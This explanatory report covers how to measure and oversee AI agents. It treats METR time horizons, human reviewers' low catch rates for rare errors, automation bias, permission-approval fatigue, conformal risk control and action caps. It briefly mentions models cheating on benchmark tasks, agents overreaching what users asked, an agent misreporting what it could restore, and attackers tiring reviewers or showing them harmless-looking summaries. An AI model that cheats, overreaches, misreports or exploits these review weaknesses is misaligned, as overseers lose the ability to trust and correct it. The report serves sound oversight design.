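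Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor of four to ten. It can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 can complete longer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50 percent success rate but shorter ones at 80 percent, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

An 80 percent success rate is still far too low for most unsupervised work. On METR's curve, the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. For Mythos Preview, the task length at 80 percent success is 5.6 times shorter than at 50 percent. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent, and ln 99 is 3.3 times ln 4. The task length at 99 percent would therefore be shorter than at 50 percent by a factor of 5.6 to the power of 3.3, or about 300, which brings it down to three and a half minutes.

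That figure is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a small error in the measured success rate could change the estimated horizon a lot.

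An agent may reliably complete some tasks at its 50 percent horizon and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long a person would need, so it doesn't show how long an agent can safely run alone. The people in METR's comparison are skilled but new to the project. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic test.

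The longest horizons are the least certain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The choice of how to count cheating can change the estimate much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, so METR treats neither figure as a sound measurement.

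METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A pilot made up of tasks that software can mark may therefore be of little use in predicting how a system will handle cases that need judgement.

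### Test scores and results in real work

Few published studies compare one system's results in a trial with its results in use. Recent work more often compares scores on standard tests with performance on real tasks. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the evidence that organisations use to govern agents, cites a study by David Rein in which software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the score from automated tests. Part of a drop between pilot and production may therefore come from a stricter definition of success in production, which is a reason to use the same definition in both.

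Newer models have not removed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard it sets for employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, reports a much larger difference. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google, based on figures the companies published about their internal work. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

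These ratios overstate the difference in performance, because the two sets of figures measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If this accounts for a factor of ten in the ratios, agents still handle tasks only a third to a quarter as long as expected from the benchmark, and some of the remaining gap may come from the extrapolation.

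## What human reviewers catch when errors are rare

Removing supervision costs the shop only what the supervision was contributing, and a clerk who reads every decision may contribute less than the shop expects. Suppose the agent has an error rate of *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

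The term with *d* covers the agent's errors that the reviewer misses, and the term with *f* covers the errors the reviewer adds. If *e* is 1 percent, *d* is 70 percent and *f* is 0.5 percent, review lowers the error rate only from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent.

| Per month (100,000 requests) | No review | Every request reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that take effect | 1,000 | 300 |
| Errors added by reviewers | 0 | 495 |
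| All errors | 1,000 | 795 |
| Serious errors | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of errors | $219,800 | $75,840 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $200,000 |

Review prevents only a fifth of the errors but about two thirds of their cost, because it catches seven of the ten serious ones. It costs the shop $56,040 a month more than it saves, but brings the agent within the shop's limit of five serious errors.

The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers catch serious and ordinary errors equally well and add only ordinary ones. But a clerk who overturns a correct refusal of a large fraudulent claim makes a serious error. If one in a hundred of the added errors were serious, reviewers would add about five serious errors a month, and review would cut serious errors only from ten to eight.

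Review lowers the overall error rate only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Here, reviewers must overturn fewer than 0.71 percent of correct decisions. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.1 percent and reviewers still caught the same share of errors and overturned the same share of correct decisions, review would raise the error rate to 0.53 percent. In practice, reviewers would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

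### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

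Reviewers miss some rare errors because people who seldom find anything get used to answering "no" quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people could catch many of these misses if allowed to correct their answers. A shop could use this by waiting a few minutes before it pays an approved refund, so the clerk can take back the approval.

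Rarity affects professionals too. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, experienced mammogram readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

Even rarer targets can be much harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game where players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

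The refund agent makes serious errors in 0.01 percent of requests. If clerks caught 27 percent of these errors, review would save $54,000 a month but cost $200,000. About seven errors would still get through, more than the five serious errors that clerks make when they decide every request themselves.

These experiments used pictures, and a $20,000 refund may stand out more than a knife in an X-ray. But reviewers may still miss serious errors more often when such errors are rare. In a driving study, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024), people were also more likely to miss very dangerous hazards when they were rare.

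### Vigilance and Bainbridge's argument

Someone who watches a running system has to be paying attention when something goes wrong, whereas a clerk can study a case file for as long as necessary. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something where little happens.

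Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But operators who only watch lose the practice they need for taking over, and they have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

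Even practised operators are asked to check the decisions of a system that was installed because it decides better or faster than they do. They can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time, so they can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. An automatic alarm can help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

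The argument is weaker for refunds, since a clerk can hold a payment and look up the order. But clerks who stop deciding refunds themselves will gradually become less familiar with what a normal request looks like, which they need to know to spot an abnormal one.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk.

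The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, partly to give the driver time to take over, but did not alert her when that second began. She was streaming a video on her phone. She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB considered probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

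The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its cars, which left the driver to record events as well as watch the road. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, so the company had little idea how well drivers were supervising the cars.

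The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's poor oversight contributed. Visual Expert, a human factors website, called it surprising that the board primarily blamed the driver after accepting that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left on the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which it had disabled before the crash.

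### Following the system's answer

Reviewers who do examine a case may still accept a wrong answer because the system gave it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

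*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions were simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

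Reviewers may be better at rejecting a false warning than at noticing that a warning is missing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, in which ten readers examined mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers the tool missed, readers found a median of 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with it. When the tool flagged something harmless, the share of cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

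False warnings can mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63 percent of the time without AI and 23 percent with it, while very experienced readers gave that rating equally often either way.

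Even so, people and a system can do better together than either does alone. The clerks get 2 percent of refunds wrong and the agent 1 percent, but the agent with reviewers gets only 0.8 percent wrong. Whether this happens depends on how often reviewers follow good advice compared with bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held, the feedback would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right on more than about 26 percent of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42 percent. Above the threshold, people with AI do better than people alone, but they may still do worse than the AI alone.

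A person working with an AI can also be less accurate than people working without one. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. Final accuracy was 85.0 percent when a person read first and 80.8 percent when the AI did, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. But the second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so reviewers don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

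### Approving an AI agent's requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, and users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless.

To learn what manual approval catches, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with automated checks. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so developers at work may do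 better.

People caught a much larger share of bad requests in an experiment where such requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 of these excessive actions, or 40 percent, so *d* was about 60 percent. The contrast with Anthropic's result fits the low-prevalence effect, although the tasks and the people also differed.

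Some reviewers don't see the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how AI agents handled files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Similarly, a clerk who sees only a customer's name and an amount can't tell that the refund agent has selected the wrong order.

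A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the agent's actions were right. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Attackers could also tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

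### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The shop can measure *d* the way Anthropic tested approvals. It takes real requests, changes the agent's decision to a wrong one, blocks any payment, and mixes these cases into the reviewers' work at random. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for *d* is about 60 to 80 percent. The shop should plant serious errors separately, because reviewers may catch a different share of them.

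Planted errors have to stay rare, or they will make reviewers look better than they are. A clerk who reads 500 requests a month normally sees about five errors, or 1 percent. Adding 50 planted errors would raise the rate to 10 percent. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets at the lower rate and 16 percent at the higher one. The shop could avoid this distortion by spreading 100 planted errors across 200 clerks.

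To measure *f*, auditors can check every decision that reviewers overturn. In the example, reviewers overturn 1,195 decisions a month, 495 of which were correct. Checking all 1,195 costs $2,390.

Planting errors may also help people notice real ones, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They missed fewer Ts when the researchers added known targets and told them after each answer whether they were right. A further experiment with two kinds of target suggested that the benefit was largely limited to the kind the researchers planted. A shop that plants only duplicate refunds may therefore do little to help its clerks find other errors.

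Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried several remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In the shop, such bursts would raise *f* along with *d*. Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The shop may avoid that problem by telling reviewers, right after they answer, that the error was planted.

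In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners did not find more targets when test cases were inserted than when two people screened each case. If two refund reviewers miss errors independently and either can overturn a decision, they catch 91 percent of errors, compared with 70 percent for one reviewer, and only about one serious error a month gets through. But they also overturn nearly twice as many correct decisions, which raises the overall error rate to 1.1 percent, higher than with no review. The shop could reduce this harm by having a third person settle disagreements.

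### Changing how reviewers work

Reviewers can decide a case before they see the system's answer, so that it can't influence their first judgment. The people in the X-ray experiment did this, yet still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists also read mammograms before seeing an AI's output. Some then changed their ratings because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. Neither result shows how much worse they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. For the shop, this method removes most of the labour saving, since the clerk has to decide every request from scratch. It is more practical on a random sample, where it gives the shop independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

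Limiting reviewers' workload might prevent the decline seen in Anthropic's test, though the test didn't measure whether a break or a shorter session restores attention. The evidence on rewards is more direct. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that showing people where they had looked didn't reliably help.

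Reviewing fewer actions does not by itself make people more careful with the rest. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for what the agent could do, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed each action. Most of their rules told the agent to ask first, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

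Sending reviewers fewer but riskier cases also makes errors more common among the cases they see. If serious refund errors occur only in large orders, as assumed earlier, a clerk who reads just those orders will see one serious error in every 200. Reviewing all 2,000 large orders a month costs only $4,000. The low-prevalence experiments suggest that the clerk would also catch a larger share of the errors, which the shop could check by planting errors among the large orders.

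## Choosing the cases and actions a system may handle alone

An organisation can let a system decide some cases alone and escalate the rest to people. It can also restrict what the system may do in the cases the system decides alone. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone, so an agent that escalates one request in ten has 90 percent coverage.

### When a case is worth a person's attention

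Suppose the refund agent has a probability *p* of getting a request wrong, and the error would cost *L*. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a clerk reviews the decision, the shop pays the cost of review, *c*, and still loses (1 − *d*)*pL* on average, because reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors. Review is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

If a review costs $2 and catches 70 percent of errors, a clerk should check a request with a possible $20 error only if the chance of that error is above about 14 percent. For a possible $20,000 error, the threshold is about 0.014 percent, or 1 in 7,000.

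The basic version of this rule is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a wrong answer costs 1, handing over a case costs *c*, and the system should hand over a case when its best answer is right with probability 1 − *c* or less. *c* can differ from case to case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule assumes the second decider is always right. With perfect reviewers, the shop's thresholds would be 10 percent and 0.01 percent. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even thresholds that account for both the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate.

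If a request carries the risk of both an ordinary and a serious error, the shop should add the two expected losses and call a clerk if the total exceeds $2 / 0.7, or $2.86. A request with a 2 percent chance of a $20 error and a 0.02 percent chance of a $20,000 error has an expected loss of $4.40. A clerk should review it, even though the agent is almost 98 percent likely to be right.

The average request has an expected loss of only $2.20, so reviewing all of them costs more than it saves. The result changes if the shop can tell which requests are risky. Suppose the riskiest tenth holds 60 percent of the loss:

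| Per month | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Loss remaining | Review plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0 | $219,800 | $219,800 |
| Every request | $200,000 | $153,860 | $65,940 | $265,940 |
| Riskiest tenth | $20,000 | $92,316 | $127,484 | $147,484 |

These totals exclude the cost of errors that reviewers add, which would be about $9,900 if they read every request and about $1,000 if they read a tenth of them.

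The cheapest of the three policies may still exceed the shop's limit of five serious errors a month. If the riskiest tenth of requests contains six of the ten serious errors, reviewers catch about four of those six, and nearly six of the ten get through. To meet the limit, the shop has to review requests that contain at least 71 percent of the serious errors, even if some of those reviews cost more than they save.

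Catch rates also vary between cases. A clerk may spot a refund on the wrong order 95 percent of the time but a well-forged photograph only 10 percent of the time. If a $20 refund has a 20 percent chance of resting on a forgery, review saves 40 cents on average and isn't worth the $2 it costs. If the refund has a 15 percent chance of being for the wrong order, review saves $2.85. The shop should therefore escalate the cases where people can help most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong.

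### Error and coverage curves

To see how well a system sorts its cases, an auditor can rank audited decisions by the system's confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident half, the most confident 70 percent, and so on. The results form a curve of error against coverage. Here is an invented curve for the refund agent, next to one for an agent with the same accuracy whose confidence carries no information:

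| Coverage | Errors a month among requests decided alone | Error rate | Errors if confidence is uninformative | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,000 | 1.00 percent | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 400 | 0.44 percent | 900 | 1 percent |
| 70 percent | 200 | 0.29 percent | 700 | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 | 0.20 percent | 500 | 1 percent |

The first 10,000 reviews include 600 errors. Lowering the share of cases the system handles alone from 70 to 50 percent adds 20,000 reviews but only 100 more errors. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors they see, the shop would pay about $570 for each one caught in these added reviews.

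The shop needs a separate curve for serious errors, or one that plots dollars lost, because an agent may have low confidence when it makes small mistakes and high confidence when it makes large ones. It should also choose the threshold on one set of requests and measure the error rate on another. A threshold chosen because it performs best on one set partly fits chance features of that set, so the error rate measured there will be too low.

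### Calibration and discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues measured both the calibration of agents' confidence and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates right decisions from wrong ones. Escalating requests that fall below a confidence threshold depends on discrimination. An agent that reports 99 percent confidence on every request and is right on 99 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to choose which requests to escalate. Another agent might report 70 percent confidence whenever it is right and 60 percent whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but escalating every request below 65 percent would catch all its errors and none of its correct decisions.

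Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The shop can group past requests by stated confidence, measure the real error rate in each group, and use that rate instead of the stated confidence. This doesn't change how the requests are ranked, so it can't improve discrimination. An operator whose model discriminates poorly, as most did in the airline tests, needs other signals, such as the value of the order, missing records, or different answers when the agent runs twice.

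The escalation rule doesn't require an exact probability for each case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that if the penalty for handing over a case is 0.2, a system only has to determine whether its answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right. It would handle the case alone at either 88 or 96 percent.

Even this is hard to establish when errors are very expensive. To show with 95 percent confidence that the serious-error rate for a group of requests is below 1 in 7,000, the shop would need about 21,000 such requests without a serious error. It has no practical way to check whether the agent's "99.99 percent sure" is accurate for a particular kind of large order. If one large order in 200 leads to a serious error, as assumed earlier, the rate is 35 times the threshold, so a clerk should see every large order, whatever confidence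 the agent reports.

### Conformal risk control

An operator can set the confidence threshold by trial and error or with a method that has a mathematical guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, which works with any model and needs no assumption about how the model's errors are distributed.

1. Collect *n* past requests for which auditors have established the right decision. These form the calibration set. Suppose there are 2,000.
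2. Give each request a loss at each possible threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent would decide the request alone and get it wrong, and 0 if it would be right or would escalate. Raising the threshold can then only lower the loss or leave it unchanged.
3. Choose a limit α for the average loss, say 0.5 percent.
4. Start with the lowest threshold and raise it until (*unsupervised errors* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than α. With these numbers, at most nine of the 2,000 requests may be unsupervised errors.
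5. Apply that threshold to new requests.

In general, if λ is the level of caution, *R*(λ) the average loss on the calibration set and *B* the largest possible loss, the method uses the smallest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

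The proof first supposes that the shop could include the new case when choosing the threshold, keeping the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases at or below α. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The shop doesn't know the new case's loss, so the method assumes the worst possible value and adds *B*. This makes the actual threshold at least as cautious as the supposed one, and more caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

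The method also isn't needlessly strict. If the cases are independent and the losses don't jump together at one threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1). For the shop, the expected loss would be between 0.4 and 0.5 percent.

The limit applies to unsupervised errors as a share of all requests. If the agent's coverage is 80 percent, 0.5 percent of all requests equals about 0.63 percent of those it decides alone. The shop can't just use the second rate in the formula, because that rate can rise with the threshold. If an agent decides 100 requests and its only error is the one it is surest about, its error rate is 1 percent. If the shop keeps only the ten most confident decisions, the rate becomes 10 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by almost any amount when losses can rise this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026)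 extends the method to these losses, but the guarantee then depends on how stable the chosen setting is when the data change slightly.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds on average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, but the shop draws only one set. With 2,000 requests and nine errors allowed, the agent's true rate of unsupervised errors would exceed 0.5 percent for about 46 percent of possible calibration sets, and 0.79 percent for 5 percent of them. To be 95 percent confident that its threshold meets the 0.5 percent limit, the shop can allow at most four errors.

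Tests by Angelopoulos and colleagues show this spread. In one, they set a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut to miss, on average, at most 10 percent of each polyp's area. They calibrated it on 1,000 images, tested it on 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10 percent. An average of 10 percent could also mean that the model misses one polyp in ten entirely and outlines the other nine perfectly.

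The guarantee doesn't apply separately to customers who write in a second language, who make 5 percent of requests. The agent could err unsupervised on 8 percent of their requests and still meet the limit if it erred on only 0.1 percent of everyone else's. The shop can calibrate a threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own audited cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to meet several limits at once, by calculating a threshold for each and using the most cautious one. The shop could use this method to set one limit for all errors and another for serious errors.

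For the limit of 5 serious errors per 100,000 requests, the calibration set must contain at least 19,999 requests. With fewer, the 1 added in the formula is enough to exceed the limit, so the agent has to escalate everything. The rule of three requires about three times as many cases, 60,000, because it gives 95 percent confidence, whereas the formula's guarantee holds only on average.

The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration set. Suppose a product recall brings in claims that make up 2 percent of requests, and the agent is confident and wrong on all of them. The rate of unsupervised errors rises from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent at the same threshold. As with a pilot's error rate, the shop can correct for a changed mix of familiar requests by reweighting the calibration cases, but it can't correct for a kind of request that the set doesn't contain.

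### Confident errors

Confident errors are the main weakness of every method described so far. A threshold can escalate only the requests on which the agent's confidence is low. In the invented curve, 100 errors a month remain in the half of requests on which the agent is most confident, and the shop would have to give up most of the agent's coverage to catch them.

When an agent is confident but wrong, whatever caused the error has often caused the confidence too. A fraudster who submits a forged invoice tries to make it look more convincing than a real one. An agent that misreads a currency will misread it the same way every time, so its answers will agree if it is run twice. As dishonest customers learn which claims the agent pays at once, more of its errors will be confident ones. An operator therefore needs some limits that apply however confident the agent is.

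### Limits that ignore confidence

A value cap is the simplest of these. If the agent can pay at most $500 per refund, no single payment can be a serious error, which the shop defined as one that puts more than $5,000 at risk. But the agent handles about 140 requests an hour, so a fault that made it pay the maximum each time could still cost $70,000 an hour, and more if it paid some requests twice. The shop therefore needs a second cap on the total paid per hour, and a third on the total paid per order so that the agent can't split a $1,200 refund into three payments. The payment system should enforce these caps in ordinary code, because the agent may get an instruction wrong.

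Caps also make conformal risk control more practical if the shop measures loss in dollars. To keep the average loss below $1 a request, the shop needs at least 19,999 calibration cases if one error can cost $20,000, but only 499 if a cap limits that cost to $500.

A cap on payments does not help customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses. The shop could let the agent approve small refunds alone and send all refusals to a clerk. In the earlier example, the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, and 600 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewing all 2,000 would cost $4,000 and correct about 420 of the wrong refusals, at less than $10 per correction.

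Operators can also limit an agent to actions that people can undo. A shop's agent might issue store credit, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it, and leave bank transfers to staff. A database agent might be able to archive records but not delete them. The operator has to test the reversal in advance rather than rely on the agent's account of what it can restore, because Replit's agent was wrong about what it could restore.

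A delay before an action becomes final gives people time to stop it. The shared fault described earlier causes about three serious errors a day, worth some $67,000, in the month it appears. If the shop holds large refunds for a day and notices the fault within that day, it may lose nothing. The delay is useless if nobody checks the refunds during it, so the shop should pair it with an automatic search for duplicates or a message to the account holder. Because the delay also makes honest customers wait, there is reason to apply it only to larger refunds.

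Restricted permissions prevent whole classes of error. If the agent's login gives access only to the order named in the request, the agent can't alter another customer's order, even if it concludes that it should. But a useful agent often needs wide access for a few unusual cases. The shop can leave those cases to people or grant the extra access for one request at a time.

All these limits also block some correct decisions, but they let the shop calculate the worst outcome without knowing how reliable the agent is.

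### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays lets software make only the easier decisions alone. The software issues the report itself when it classifies an image as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain why this appeals in Britain, which has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

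The developer has to balance sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that the software flags, against specificity, the share of normal images that it clears. According to Nash and colleagues, studies that set the threshold for autonomous use report sensitivities above 99 percent but specificities of only 28 to 67 percent. The software therefore sends many normal images to radiologists to avoid missing abnormal ones.

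Software that handles only normal chest X-rays can cover a limited share of a hospital's images, because many aren't normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* reports that 29 percent of images from several centres were normal and that the software could identify half of those. That would cut reporting work by about 15 percent, while earlier studies had estimated 8 to 17 percent. The actual reduction would depend on the threshold, the patients and the definition of normal.

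The patients matter for safety as well. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence, reports that between 1 and 20 percent of chest X-rays show disease, in a discussion of preventive screening. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, and reads 1,000 images in each of two settings:

| | Hospital, 29 percent normal | Screening, 95 percent normal |
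|---|---|---|
| Normal images cleared | 145 | 475 |
| Abnormal images cleared by mistake | 7 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 15 percent | 48 percent |
| Share of the software's reports that are wrong | 4.7 percent | 0.1 percent |

The same software is wrong in about one in 20 of its hospital reports and one in 1,000 of its screening reports. A sensitivity of 99 percent is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a report of "normal" unless the doctor also knows who the patients are.

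The harm from the seven missed images would depend on what counts as abnormal. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition. One study counted an image as normal only if it showed no abnormalities, not even chronic changes, and put images with minor findings in a separate category. Overlooking an old scar is an error under that definition of normal, but it may not affect treatment.

Radiologists also miss findings on chest X-rays. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a retrospective study of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists at two institutions had already reported. Software compared each image with the written report and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist judged 47 of these to be clinically relevant misses, and the institutions' own radiologists confirmed 35, or about 1.4 per 1,000 X-rays. Lung nodules accounted for 25 of the 35.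 The true rate is probably higher, because the study could find only misses that the software flagged. The measured rate can't be compared directly with the seven missed images in the table, which were counted whether or not the finding was clinically important.

Once the software reports alone, hospitals can no longer find its mistakes in the usual way, by comparing its readings with a radiologist's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the images the software has classified as normal. They also propose that the treating doctor be able to request a radiologist's reading. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and software that analyses only the image can't take that history or those symptoms into account.

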